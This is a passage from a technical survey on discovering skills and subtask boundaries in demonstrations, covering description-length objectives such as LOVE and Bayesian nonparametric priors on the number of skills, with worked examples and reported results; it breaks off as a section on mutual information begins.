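An earlier model, DDO (discovery of deep options), doesn't need M. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which every skill has its own termination rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. When a skill stops, a higher-level policy picks the next one. Each choice depends only on the current state and the current skill, so a standard algorithm can sum over all possible segmentations without listing them. Training adjusts the networks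 to raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. On recordings of robot-assisted surgery, the resulting structure matched expert annotation with 72% accuracy.

DDO still needs a fixed number of skills. In *DDCO*, Krishnan, Fox and colleagues (2017) extended DDO to continuous movements and chose that number by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held out of training. Bayesian nonparametric versions of such models do not fix the number in advance. Neither approach stops a skill from ending too soon, because the likelihood contains no penalty for switching as such. In *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning from Hierarchy Aware Policies*, Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018) examined DDO's skills in several domains and found that they ended prematurely and tended to collapse into the same behaviour.

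*Variational Temporal Abstraction* (Kim, Ahn and Bengio, 2019) introduces VTA, a model built for video rather than actions. VTA gives each frame a binary variable m that equals 1 where a segment ends. Another variable, z, describes the segment and stays the same until m equals 1, and a third describes each frame. Kim and colleagues also limit the number of segments and their length. For 20-frame videos of balls that change colour when they hit a wall, they allow at most five segments of up to ten frames each.

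With these limits, VTA placed boundaries at bounces and colour changes. Kim and colleagues report that without them, the model became an ordinary sequence model with no segments. In a second experiment, on video from a maze, VTA and the ordinary model reached similar values of the training objective, so the objective gave little reason to prefer a segmented description to an unsegmented one.

### The training objective as a code length

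CompILE and VTA share that objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Write q(b, z) for the probabilities that the encoder gives to boundaries and labels. For any encoder,

log p(a | s) ≥ E[ log p(a | s, b, z) ] − KL( q(b, z) ‖ p(b, z) )

The expectation E averages over the encoder's guesses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's probabilities are from the prior and is zero when they agree. With the signs reversed, the right-hand side is the number of bits needed to specify the actions once the receiver knows the segmentation, plus the number needed to specify the segmentation itself.

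The second part is smaller than the number of bits needed to send the labels, and Jiang and colleagues cite the "bits-back" argument as the reason. The sender can use bits from other data it has to send to choose among the possible segmentations. After decoding the demonstration, the receiver can run the same encoder and recover those bits. The second part is therefore the number of bits used to send the labels minus the number recovered.

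With the dictionary K, D, G and KD, the demonstration KDG has a parse of four bits (KD, G) and a parse of six bits (K, D, G). If the encoder always picks the short parse, the code length is 4 bits. If it picks the short parse 80% of the time, the average parse takes 4.4 bits, but each choice carries 0.72 bits of other data. The net length is 3.68 bits, which is exactly the marginal code length. The negative ELBO is never less than the marginal code length, and equals it when the encoder picks parses in proportion to their probability. The negative ELBO can therefore be low even when the encoder has not settled on a single segmentation.

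The ELBO also does not determine the segmentation because it counts the description length of the demonstrations but not of the networks. It corresponds to the L(D given H) column in the key-door-gem table, where memorising whole demonstrations gave the lowest value. The prior can also adapt. In VTA, a network predicts the probability of a boundary, and if it learns to predict one at every step with certainty, boundaries add nothing to the description length. The variable for single frames can also carry information that the segment description would otherwise have to supply, which may be why the unsegmented model did as well in the maze.

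Jiang and colleagues make the general point by imagining a model with as many latent variables as there are numbers in the data. The bits-back code is still asymptotically optimal, but nothing encourages the latent variables to form a useful summary. Many researchers also change the weight of the KL term. Kipf and colleagues multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1, and with any factor below 1 the total is no longer the length of a working code.

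### Paying for skills only at boundaries

LOVE (learning options via compression), the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps VTA's boundary variables, adds actions, and makes the segment descriptions discrete skill labels. It also adds a second code length to the objective. Suppose the receiver has the trained networks and can run the same environment from the same starting state. The sender transmits one label. The receiver follows that skill's policy until the termination rule stops it, and then needs the next label. Labels inside a segment are copies of the first, so the sender never has to transmit them. If p is the prior on labels, the expected cost of a demonstration is

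cost(p) = −E[ Σₜ mₜ · log p(zₜ) ]

where mₜ is 1 at the start of a segment and 0 elsewhere.

This leaves the choice of prior. Let n be the average number of skills per demonstration and p* the frequency with which each skill actually occurs at boundaries. The cost can then be written as

cost(p) = n × [ H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p) ]

H is the entropy, the average number of bits per label under the best code for those frequencies. The KL term is never negative and vanishes when p equals p*, so the best prior is the empirical frequency of the skills. What remains is

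code length = n × H(p*)

or skills per demonstration times the entropy of the skill distribution. Dividing the demonstrations into more segments raises n, and using many skills equally often raises H. A few skills that do most of the work are cheap, and some of the available labels may go unused.

The eight key-door-gem demonstrations contain K, D and G eight times each, so the product is 3 × 1.58, or about 4.75 bits per demonstration. Cutting every subtask in half gives 6 × 2.58, or 15.5 bits. One skill per demonstration gives 1 × 3, or 3 bits, which is still the lowest.

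The same is true outside the game. If an algorithm replaces each pair of consecutive skills with one joint skill, it halves n. The entropy of a pair is at most twice the entropy of a single label, so n times the entropy per label falls or stays the same. LOVE's penalty therefore strongly discourages unnecessary boundaries but never discourages merging, provided there are enough labels for the merged skills and the networks can learn them. In a full two-part code, the length of the dictionary limits merging. LOVE relies instead on the networks' tendency towards simple solutions, and Jiang and colleagues list a direct penalty on model length as future work.

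The penalty also needs a safeguard against descriptions that are short because they are wrong. LOVE minimises the code length subject to a limit on the negative ELBO:

minimise n × H(p*), subject to −ELBO ≤ C

During training, the algorithm raises the penalty's weight while the model stays within the limit and lowers it when the model exceeds the limit. For the experiments on demonstrations, Jiang and colleagues set the weight of the ELBO's KL term to zero, so the limit applied only to reconstruction errors. They did this because including the KL term often left the model unable to reproduce the actions. They leave open whether the new penalty corresponds exactly to some Bayesian prior.

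Jiang and colleagues also added a rule that doesn't come from the derivation, requiring each skill to last at least three steps during training on demonstrations. Without this rule, training that arrives at one-action skills rarely escapes them, despite their high code length, because small changes don't improve the objective. Greedy merging has a similar problem, since the best description exists but the search has no easy path to it. Jiang and colleagues lift the requirement after this training. They consider it much weaker than knowing the number of segments, because useful skills almost always last longer than one action, but it still gives the model information about the answer.

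### Recovering coloured patterns

Jiang and colleagues ran a test on artificial video without a minimum skill length, which isolates the effect of the penalty. Each frame is a single colour. In the Simple Colors dataset, each sequence consists of six patterns drawn at random: three yellow frames (probability 0.4), three blue frames (0.4) or three green frames (0.2). In Conditional Colors, the three patterns are equally likely, but the yellow frames turn purple if the previous pattern was yellow or blue.

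The baseline was VTA's objective without the penalty. In the table, precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are correct, recall is the share of reference boundaries the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Code lengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Measure | Simple, VTA | Simple, LOVE | Conditional, VTA | Conditional, LOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ELBO (lower is better) | 2,868 | 2,838 | 2,832 | 2,827 |
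| Precision | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Code length of labels | 7.58 | 6.34 | 9.17 | 6.83 |

The two objectives give almost the same ELBO but different boundaries, as one would expect if the ELBO doesn't determine where the boundaries go. Most of the improvement is in precision, so the penalty mainly removed false boundaries. It also made the results more consistent. Over five runs on Simple Colors, F1 varied around its mean by 0.13 for VTA and by 0.02 for LOVE, which adds the penalty.

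The baseline is weaker than VTA as Kim and colleagues designed it, because Jiang and colleagues removed its limits on the number and length of segments. They did so because a researcher usually doesn't know the right limits in advance, but Kim and colleagues had already reported that their model failed without them. The comparison shows that the penalty can replace information about segment length, but not that it does better than a model that has such information.

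According to Jiang and colleagues, the best code for Simple Colors has one descriptor for each of the three patterns and takes 6.32 nats per sequence. A code with nine descriptors, one for each ordered pair of patterns, is equally short because it uses half as many labels, each with twice the entropy. The model had ten descriptors available, so it could have learned the nine pairs and missed every second boundary without increasing the penalty. It learned the single patterns instead, which must be partly due to the networks, since three short patterns are presumably easier for them to learn than nine long ones. A penalty that also included the length of the dictionary would have explicitly favored the single patterns.

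In rare cases the code length fell below the optimum because the penalty had too much weight, and the model no longer reconstructed the frames properly. In a separate comparison on Conditional Colors, fixed weights between 0.01 and 1 gave F1 scores from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.83 for VTA, so a badly chosen weight removed the advantage. Adjusting the weight automatically, with a limit C set slightly above the loss that the model reached without compression, gave 0.99.

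### Collecting objects in a grid

For the test on demonstrations, Jiang and colleagues used Kipf and colleagues' grid world, in which a character walks around walls and picks up three objects in order. They trained every model on 2,000 demonstrations generated by breadth-first search and scored its segments against a reference with one segment per object. They trained their implementation of DDO's model with VTA's procedure instead of the original one.

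| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| VTA, at least three steps per skill | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DDO, at least three steps per skill | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| VTA | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| DDO | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The three-step minimum segment length stopped the likelihood-trained models from cutting after almost every action, but it hardly improved F1, so the improvement to 0.92 comes from the penalty.

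The experimenters built the subtasks into the data. They gave the search program one object at a time, and it took a shortest path to each. The recordings leave out the instruction that names the next object, so after each pickup nothing in the state shows where the character will go next. Only at these points does a new label save more bits than it adds. A person who planned a route through all three objects, or stopped to look around, might not produce this pattern.

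The small number of labels also helped to prevent merging. Three objects chosen from six can be collected in 120 different orders. The model's ten labels give only 110 descriptions of one or two labels, so any code that reproduces every order must use at least three labels for some demonstrations. With a few hundred labels, a single skill could in principle have covered a whole demonstration, and the penalty would have favoured it.

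Even where the boundaries are right, the labels don't match the task's instructions, which name types of object, such as a tree or a diamond. Jiang and colleagues found that each of LOVE's skills picked up all types about equally often but tended to favour a location. One skill fetched objects above the character, and another fetched those above and to the right. Kipf and colleagues had seen the same in CompILE. If someone moved the tree, a demonstrator whose subtask was to fetch it would go to its new place, while a skill for fetching things from the upper right might pick up something else. Boundary scores don't measure whether a skill would do what the demonstrator would have done in different circumstances.

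Jiang and colleagues then gave the skills to agents learning new tasks from reward. In tasks with three objects, DDO with a minimum length learned about as fast as LOVE, despite an F1 of 0.35. Its skills ended at places that seemed random, but they moved towards objects, which probably helped the agent explore. VTA's skills gave no benefit over having none. Correct boundaries mattered more in tasks with five objects. When the agent received a reward for each object, DDO needed more than eight times as many steps as LOVE. When the reward came only after all five, LOVE reached an average return of 0.7 out of 1 and every other method stayed at zero. In a three-dimensional version with camera images, LOVE learned from demonstrations with two objects and came close to the maximum return on tasks with four.

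The programs that produced these demonstrations all took direct or nearly direct routes. Jiang and colleagues expect LOVE to work when many recordings solve related tasks in similar ways. They name noisy data as an open problem, because the skills might fit unhelpful behaviour. CompILE's poor results on the wandering Minecraft agent suggest that this problem can be large, though CompILE has no description-length penalty and Harvey and colleagues didn't test LOVE. A later variant of the penalty uses language to guide the segmentation.

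### From shorter descriptions to faster learning

Before LOVE, Zhang, Pertsch and colleagues (2021) had already applied the principle to a neural method in *Minimum Description Length Skills for Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a "code book" of skills that compresses a large set of past experience as much as possible. They intended the description length to balance the number of skills against their complexity, and reported better results than heuristic definitions of skills on a long maze task. According to Jiang and colleagues, this method differs from LOVE because it compresses the latent variables at every time step, which in general isn't the shortest code, and because its skills are fixed courses of action that don't respond to the state.

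Both papers assume that skills which compress experience will speed up learning. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, examine that assumption for environments where every action has a certain outcome and the only reward comes at the goal. They define the difficulty of learning from experience as

difficulty = number of available actions × average length of the shortest solution

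Solution length matters because information about the reward spreads backwards from the goal one decision at a time. The number of actions matters because the agent has to try them all. A new skill shortens solutions but adds an action, so it can help or harm.

How much it can help depends on a quantity that Li and colleagues call p-incompressibility, where p is the distribution of starting states that matter. Leaving out a small correction for marking where a solution ends, it is

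incompressibility ≈ H(solutions written with skills) ÷ [ average length in basic actions × log(number of basic actions) ]

The numerator is the number of bits that the best code needs for a solution, and the denominator is the number needed to write it out action by action. If A₀ is the number of basic actions and A₊ the number after adding skills, Li and colleagues prove that

new difficulty ÷ old difficulty ≥ (A₊ · log A₀) ÷ (A₀ · log A₊) × incompressibility

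If an environment has four actions and a researcher adds four skills, the factor in front is 4/3. If the incompressibility is 0.5, the skills can reduce the difficulty by at most a third. At 0.8, the bound is about 1.07, so any four skills with an incompressibility that high make learning from experience harder.

LOVE's objective follows from this bound. For a fixed number of skills, minimising the bound means minimising the entropy of the rewritten solutions. That entropy is hard to estimate from a small sample, but treating each solution as a series of independent draws from the skill distribution reduces it to the entropy of the solution length plus the average length times the entropy per skill. Dropping the first term, which is often much smaller, leaves n × H(p*). Using a uniform code for skills instead gives the number of segments times the logarithm of the number of skills, the same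 form as the segmentation term that Xu and colleagues use.

Li and colleagues also tested LOVE's skills in four environments. They divided the amount of experience an agent needed with the skills by the amount it needed without them, and compared this ratio with the incompressibility of the original environment.

| Environment | Incompressibility | Experience needed with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff, one starting point | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
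| Collecting two objects | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| Sliding puzzle with eight tiles | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The order agrees with the theory, but there are only four environments, and the margins of error for the two puzzles overlap. The table also can't show whether skills did harm, because Li and colleagues entered a 1 whenever skills failed to help.

The proof concerns the speed of learning and only limits the possible benefit, so skills that lower the bound don't necessarily lower the difficulty. The argument also uses the shortest available solutions, not ones from a demonstrator. Li and colleagues note that if a skill may do anything, one skill that solves the task from every starting state reduces the incompressibility to zero and every solution to a single decision. No other skill could be more useful to an agent seeking the reward. But this degenerate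 decomposition has no internal boundaries, so it would reveal nothing about the subtasks of the person who demonstrated the task.

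## How do Bayesian nonparametric priors decide how many subtasks there are?

HiSD, CompILE and LOVE each require the researcher to set the number of skills, segments or available labels in advance. A Bayesian nonparametric prior instead lets the number of skills grow with the data. It gives some probability to every possible number, and the demonstrations then shift those probabilities.

### The Chinese restaurant process

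The Chinese restaurant process is the standard prior of this kind. Its name comes from an image of customers who enter a restaurant with unlimited tables and prefer the crowded ones. Here the customers are segments and the tables are skills. Suppose n segments have arrived, of which nₖ belong to skill k. The next segment

joins skill k with probability nₖ / (n + α)

starts a new skill with probability α / (n + α)

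The concentration parameter α is a positive number, and a larger α makes new skills more probable.

Take α = 1 and two demonstrations from the key-door-gem game, KDG and KKD. The first segment has to start a skill. The probabilities of the other five are 1/2 (D is new), 1/3 (G is new), 1/4 (K joins one earlier K), 2/5 (K joins two) and 1/6 (D joins one). Their product is 1/360. The segments could arrive in any other order and the product would be the same, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) give the general formula for n segments in s groups of sizes a₁ to aₛ:

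P(grouping) = αˢ × Πⱼ (aⱼ − 1)! ÷ [ α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1) ]

With groups of three, two and one, this is 2! × 1! × 0! ÷ 6!, which is again 1/360.

The expected number of skills grows roughly as α times the logarithm of n, the number of segments. With α = 1, the expected number is 3.8 for 24 segments, 6.1 for 240 and 8.4 for 2,400. These figures come from the prior alone and don't depend on what the segments contain. Tomov and colleagues use the same prior in a model of how people plan.

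### What an extra skill costs

The algorithm scores a grouping by multiplying its prior probability by the marginal likelihood of each group, which is the probability of the group's segments averaged over every skill the prior allows. In the game, where a skill takes 12 bits to spell out, a group of identical segments has a marginal likelihood of 1/4,096, regardless of its size. A group that mixes K and D has a marginal likelihood of zero because no single string produces both.

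The score is the length of a code in which the sender goes through the segments in order and names each one's skill, using the restaurant probabilities. When a skill first appears, the sender also spells out its four actions. The table compares this code with the two-part code for the 24 segments of the eight demonstrations.

| Grouping of the 24 segments | Two-part code, bits | Restaurant process (α = 1), bits |
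|---|---|---|
| K, D and G | 74 | 78 |
| K, D and G, with one K listed as a separate skill | 96 | 93 |
| Every segment a separate skill | 398 | 367 |

The two codes rank the groupings in the same order. Both use 12 bits to encode the actions of a duplicate skill. The restaurant code is 4 bits longer for the best grouping because it works without the receiver already knowing that there are three skills. It has no separate dictionary, since each skill's definition is encoded with the first segment that uses it.

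The parameter α sets the penalty for each skill. Each skill multiplies the prior by another factor of α, so reducing α from 1 to 0.01 raises the penalty by about 6.6 bits per skill. The Chinese restaurant process still requires someone to choose α or a prior for it, and that choice affects how many skills are found.

Most skills in robotics have continuous parameters, such as a target position. A Dirichlet process mixture combines the restaurant process with a distribution over such parameters. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) bounds how much less probability this model assigns to the data than the true distribution does. As a code length for n data points, the bound is ½ log₂ n bits for each free parameter of the true mixture, plus α/2 × log₂ n bits and a constant. A two-part code with the best rounding also uses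 ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. Three clusters of points in a plane have six coordinates and two free weights, so with α = 1 and 1,024 points the bound is 45 bits plus the constant, and only 5 of those 45 bits come from leaving the number of clusters open.

### Sharing skills and staying in them

Real recordings are unsegmented. A hidden Markov model gives every time step an unobserved skill label and places a boundary wherever the label changes. Each skill has its own probabilities for the next label and its own rule for producing the observed movement.

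The hierarchical Dirichlet process lets demonstrations share skills. It draws one list of skills with overall popularities β₁, β₂ and so on, then draws each demonstration's own skill frequencies around those popularities. A separate restaurant process for each demonstration would never find a shared skill, because two draws from a continuous range of possible skills almost never coincide. In restaurant terms, each demonstration is a branch of a chain, and each skill is a dish on the chain's menu. A new table at any branch usually gets a dish that many tables in the chain already have, and occasionally gets a new one. In a hidden Markov model, the probabilities of moving from each skill to the next are drawn around the same overall popularities, so every skill leads to skills on the shared list.

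This construction treats staying in a skill like any other transition. If four skills are equally popular, the expected probability of continuing the current one is 0.25 under the prior. A skill with exactly that probability of continuing would last 1.3 steps on average, while a two-second reach recorded 30 times a second lasts 60 steps. The observations can outweigh the prior when the skills are clearly different. But if two skills fit a movement about equally well, noise can switch the label back and forth, so the model can represent one smooth reach as a rapid alternation between two redundant skills.

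The "sticky" version, due to Emily Fox (a different Fox from the lead author of DDO) and colleagues, adds a bonus κ for self-transitions. The expected probability of staying in skill j becomes

(α βⱼ + κ) / (α + κ)

With α = 2, βⱼ = 0.25 and κ = 88, this probability is 59/60, which corresponds to an average duration of 60 steps. Each step inside the skill then takes 0.02 bits, and leaving it takes 5.9 bits, plus the bits needed to name the next skill. LOVE reaches a similar result by counting bits for labels only at boundaries. The bonus also builds in an assumption about how long skills last, much like CompILE's prior on segment length, although researchers can put a prior on κ and update it from the recordings.

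The hierarchical Dirichlet process gives every skill some probability in every demonstration, even if it is small. The beta process instead gives each demonstration a yes-or-no entry for every skill, and the demonstration moves only among the skills marked yes. If four of the first seven demonstrations include opening a door, the eighth includes it with probability 4/8. The eighth also introduces γ/8 new skills on average, where γ is the expected number of skills per demonstration. With γ = 3, the prior expects about eight different skills across eight demonstrations. This suits collections in which people perform related but different tasks, because the model can exclude a skill from the recording of a person who never uses it.

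### Skills as motions, subgoals and rewards

A prior over the number of skills needs a definition of a skill, and researchers have used at least three. In *Sharing Features among Dynamical Systems with Beta Processes* (2009), Emily Fox and colleagues defined a skill as a pattern of motion. Their model, the beta-process autoregressive hidden Markov model, predicts the next measurement yₜ from the last r measurements with a linear rule:

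yₜ = A₁⁽ᵏ⁾ yₜ₋₁ + … + Aᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾ yₜ₋ᵣ + noise

Each skill k has its own matrices A and noise. The model was applied to motion-capture recordings of people exercising, where a squat or a jumping jack has a characteristic rhythm.

Niekum and colleagues (2012) applied the method to robots. They segmented demonstrations with the beta-process model, then fitted a hand-designed movement primitive to each segment so that the robot could repeat the motion towards a new target. In later work, which Willibald and Lee (2025) describe in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, they linked the segments in a graph and split a node according to what had come before it, so that a single pattern of motion could appear as several stages of a task. Grigore and Scassellati (2017) also added to the beta-process model, using a clustering procedure to choose how fine the motion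 primitives should be because the prior alone did not give them a usable level of detail.

Michini and How (2012) instead explained segments by subgoals, which are states the demonstrator is trying to reach. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions. A Dirichlet process mixture assigns each recorded step to a subgoal, and an action is more probable the better it serves that subgoal. Two walks to the same door from opposite sides can then count as one skill, even though the motions differ.

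An ordinary Dirichlet process mixture ignores the order of the steps, so neighbouring steps get no special encouragement to share a subgoal. Šošić and colleagues (2018) replaced the restaurant process with a distance-dependent version, in which steps that are close in space or time are more likely to belong together. Willibald and Lee tackle a related weakness. Michini and How judge an action by itself, and a single step to the right is a good step towards almost everything on the right. Willibald and Lee therefore compare the whole stretch from an action to a candidate subgoal g with the best possible route:

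ε = Q(demonstrated route to g) / V(best route to g)

Q and V are discounted rewards, and the only reward is for reaching g. If the discount is 0.9 per step and the demonstrator took twelve steps when eight would have been enough, ε is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For a detour around an obstacle, ε is still 1 if no shorter route exists.

Their model also gives each skill a typical range of contact forces and other features. In one of their tasks, a robot presses a gripper against a box, keeps contact with its side wall, and rotates the gripper until it locks. Positions alone would not show how hard the robot has to press. The system infers the skills from as few as three hand-guided demonstrations. Willibald and Lee report that its segmentation outperformed existing methods on force-based tasks with two robots. They assume that the demonstrator reaches every skill's subgoal in every demonstration,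 so the model searches for one common sequence. It would suit three demonstrations of KDG better than a mixture of KDG and KKD.

Ranchod and colleagues (2015) let each segment have its own reward function. Ranchod's thesis, *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (2017), explains why with the example of an agent that has to reach a flag without crossing a swamp. A reward function can represent the need to avoid the swamp, which a single target state can't. The algorithm, nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation, combines a beta-process hidden Markov model with inverse reinforcement learning, so each skill on the shared list is an objective.

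Ranchod tested the algorithm on simulated agents whose objective changed partway through. A quadcopter first flew through as many hoops as it could and then avoided them, and a robot arm alternated between carrying two objects to a marked place. In the driving simulation, he compared the algorithm with methods that included segmentation by subgoal states and by linear dynamics, on recordings of 128 and 500 steps. Ranchod reports that the algorithm recovered the component skills in these simulations. On a physical robot that made drinks, he compared the segments with hand-labelled ones and counted how many correct commands in a row a drink required with and without the inferred skills. He concluded that the skills were useful there too.

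The simulations have an advantage over most benchmarks because their reference boundaries are the points where the demonstrator's objective changes. But this also favours a method that looks for such changes. A person making a drink might keep one objective throughout and still think of the task in stages.

Models with the same prior over the number of skills can still infer different numbers, because they define a skill differently. Suppose a person walks around the swamp to the flag. A linear motion model may need a new skill at every turn. A subgoal model needs at least two skills, one for a point beside the swamp and one for the flag. A reward function that penalises the swamp explains the whole walk with one skill. Willibald and Lee note the same effect in work by Park and colleagues (2020), whose model added constraints to Michini and How's subgoals and could then describe complex behaviour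 with fewer segments.

### Neural models with an open number of skills

*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) gave a neural model similar to DDO a prior over infinitely many options. The prior breaks a stick of length 1 into pieces, one for each option. The first option gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. The parameter α controls how large these fractions tend to be. When α = 1, the average pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

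A computer can't store infinitely many options, so training starts with a few and adds more. At regular intervals, the algorithm measures each option's usage, which is the share of recorded steps where that option gives the recorded action a higher probability than any other option does. If there are m options and each has a usage of at least δ/m, the algorithm adds another. Villecroze and colleagues set δ to 0.5, so a model with four options gets a fifth option once each of the four has a usage of at least 12.5%.

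Villecroze and colleagues tested the rule on a task in which an agent receives a message at the start and has to repeat it four steps later. The policies see only the current observation, so the model needs one option per message to carry the message forward. The rule should stop adding options when one goes unused, which happens at one more than the number of messages. Over a range of vocabulary sizes, the model found enough options and never more than one too many. This result depended on an extra term in the objective that rewards the model for using all its options equally within a demonstration. Without it, performance fell sharply because training got stuck with too few options. LOVE's penalty has the opposite effect, since it is lower when the model uses a few skills most of the time. Villecroze and colleagues' method therefore adds skills partly by counteracting the pressure towards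 short descriptions.

They then learned options from 1,000 recordings of a trained agent playing each of several Atari games and gave these options to a new agent as extra actions. The table gives average rewards for three games, with recordings of 300 steps. The models with a fixed number of skills had seven, except that DDO had eleven in Breakout.

| Game | Their model, fixed number | Their model, learned number | CompILE, fixed | CompILE, learned | DDO, fixed |
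|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 317 | 261 | 0 | 93 | 0.3 |
| Breakout | 36.6 | 31.6 | 18.6 | 27.4 | 26.5 |
| Space Invaders | 583 | 531 | 439 | 470 | 479 |

Learning the number of options avoids a search over settings, with a modest loss in performance in these games. Villecroze and colleagues found that the learned number did as well as the best fixed number in all their games except Asterix and Space Invaders, and only the Space Invaders gap is clearly larger than the margins of error. They had no reference boundaries for Atari, so these results measure only how useful the options were. They restricted each option's policy to a single linear layer so that no option could reproduce a whole recording. With a richer policy, one option could cover more behaviour, and the learned number would presumably fall.

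HELIOS, a more recent system, shows that a plausible number of clusters can be misleading. In *Robotic Long-Horizon Manipulation with Bayesian Non-parametric Skill Priors*, Meng, Yao and colleagues (2025) encode short, fixed-length action sequences as points and fit a Dirichlet process mixture to them. The algorithm adds clusters where the current ones fit poorly and merges two clusters when that improves the ELBO. They trained it on 400 recordings of a person remotely operating a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The number of clusters sometimes reached twelve early in training, then settled between six and eight.

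The average number of clusters was seven, and the clusters were types of motion: picking, placing, pulling, rotating, toggling, exploring to the left, and exploring to the right. A subtask may need several of these motions, and several subtasks may use the same one, such as pulling. The kitchen also has seven subtasks, such as opening the microwave and turning on a burner, but the recordings contain only four of them. When an agent later worked in the kitchen, the two exploring skills made up 46% of its skill use.

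The prior still helped the agent. HELIOS earned 8% more reward than a system with a single-Gaussian prior on one set of tasks, 27% more on another and 29% more in the kitchen. Meng and colleagues didn't compare it with a mixture that had a fixed number of clusters, such as seven, so the gain may come from having several clusters rather than from learning how many to use. Other researchers still set the number by hand. *SkillPlug* (2026), a method for adapting robots to new tasks from a few examples, compared two, four and six skills and got most of the benefit with four. Two of those four skills were already active at much the same times, and using six increased the redundancy.

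### Does more data lead to the right number?

Population geneticists faced a similar problem before roboticists did. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, describe how researchers used a Dirichlet process mixture to infer the number of populations from genetic samples of 216 impalas, a species with two subspecies. The researchers assumed that the number of clusters would indicate the number of populations. Miller and Harrison tested the method on simulated points from four Gaussian distributions. A typical grouping had four large clusters and two tiny extra ones, and more data didn't make the posterior settle on four.

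They proved that if the data come from a mixture with a finite number t of components and α stays fixed, the posterior probability of exactly t clusters doesn't converge to 1 as the amount of data grows. This holds even when the model uses the correct family of components. The theorem covers Gaussian, exponential and many other families, including essentially all discrete ones.

Miller and Harrison trace the problem mainly to the sizes of the groups, rather than to the growing number of skills in the prior. Given the number of clusters, the prior probability of sizes a₁ to aₜ is proportional to 1/(a₁ × … × aₜ), so it favours divisions in which some clusters are very small. In the game, more data doesn't remove these small clusters. With eight copies each of K, D and G, separating one segment from its group divides the prior by 7, because the group's factor falls from 7! to 6!. Spelling out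 the segment's actions again adds a factor of 1/4,096. Any of the 24 segments could be the one separated, so the odds of such a grouping against the correct one are 24/(7 × 4,096), or about 0.0008. With 800 copies of each, there are 2,400 candidates and the divisor is 799, so the odds are still about 0.0007. They can never fall below 3/4,096, however many copies there are.

These odds are small because the game has no noise and a duplicate skill gains nothing. A robot's reaches vary, so a separate skill can fit one unusual reach better than the shared skill does, which offsets some of the penalty for adding it. A two-part code avoids the problem in the game because it selects the single shortest description, which always has three skills. The extra probability appears only when the algorithm adds up the many slightly worse groupings.

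Miller and Harrison attribute the inconsistency to a misapplication of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a defect in them, since the same models estimate the overall distribution of the data very well. They recommend putting a prior on the number of components itself. They also conjectured that the inconsistency could persist with a prior on α, but Ascolani and colleagues later showed that such a prior can remove it. As data accumulate, the posterior for α shrinks towards zero, so the penalty for adding a new skill keeps growing. But their general proof requires components confined to bounded intervals, with centres further apart than the width of an interval. For Gaussian components, they proved the result only for data whose values are all identical. *CliPS* (2026), a method for describing clusters, still allows Dirichlet process mixtures to be used to find the number of clusters,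 provided α has a prior.

In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) extended the negative result to a wider class of nonparametric priors and to finite models that allow more components than the data need. They also extended a repair by Guha and colleagues that processes the clusters after fitting and recovers the right number with enough data. Both this repair and a prior on the number of components rely on the model having the right family of components. Alamichel and colleagues cite a result by Cai and colleagues (2021) showing that when the family is wrong, the inferred number of components grows without limit as data are added, even with a prior on that number.

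Ascolani gives the most favourable account of the original model. He proves that if the components are smooth and come from the correct family, the share of observations outside the main clusters (one per true component) shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n. The number of clusters still grows like log n, at least when α is large enough. He concludes that the grouping is otherwise nearly right, but that the number of clusters is a peculiar summary of it.

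These theorems concern mixtures, not hidden Markov models, and they assume that the true number of components is finite. A person cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen may keep doing new things, in which case the inferred number of subtasks should grow with the recordings. Where the repertoire is finite, Ascolani's result suggests looking at the large clusters and ignoring the tiny ones. That is reasonable for recovering routines, but a subtask the demonstrator performed only twice also produces a tiny cluster, and neither its size nor the prior distinguishes it from a spurious one.

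Cai and colleagues' result is more worrying for demonstrations. People don't move according to linear rules or single-layer policies, so every model in this family has somewhat wrong components. One skill may describe all the reaches adequately when there are only a few recordings. With thousands, the difference between fast and slow reaches becomes clear enough that adding a skill improves the fit by more than the prior penalizes it. The inferred number is then how many simple pieces a good approximation needs at that sample size, even though the demonstrator may have had only one subtask.

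## How do mutual information and rate-distortion criteria place boundaries?

A description of a demonstration can be shorter if it doesn't have to be exact. Rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off between the rate, which is the number of bits the description uses, and the distortion, which measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Several methods for finding skills or subgoals borrow quantities from this theory. Researchers often group these methods as information-theoretic skill discovery, but they differ in what they compress, and one large family doesn't compress anything.

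| Approach | What it compresses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable skills | Nothing | The ability to tell from a state which skill is active |
| Goal information | How much the agent's actions depend on its goal | Reward |
| State abstraction | The description of the current state | The demonstrator's choice of action |
| Steering a trained model | What a controller receives about the rest of the recording | The recorded actions |

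All four use mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

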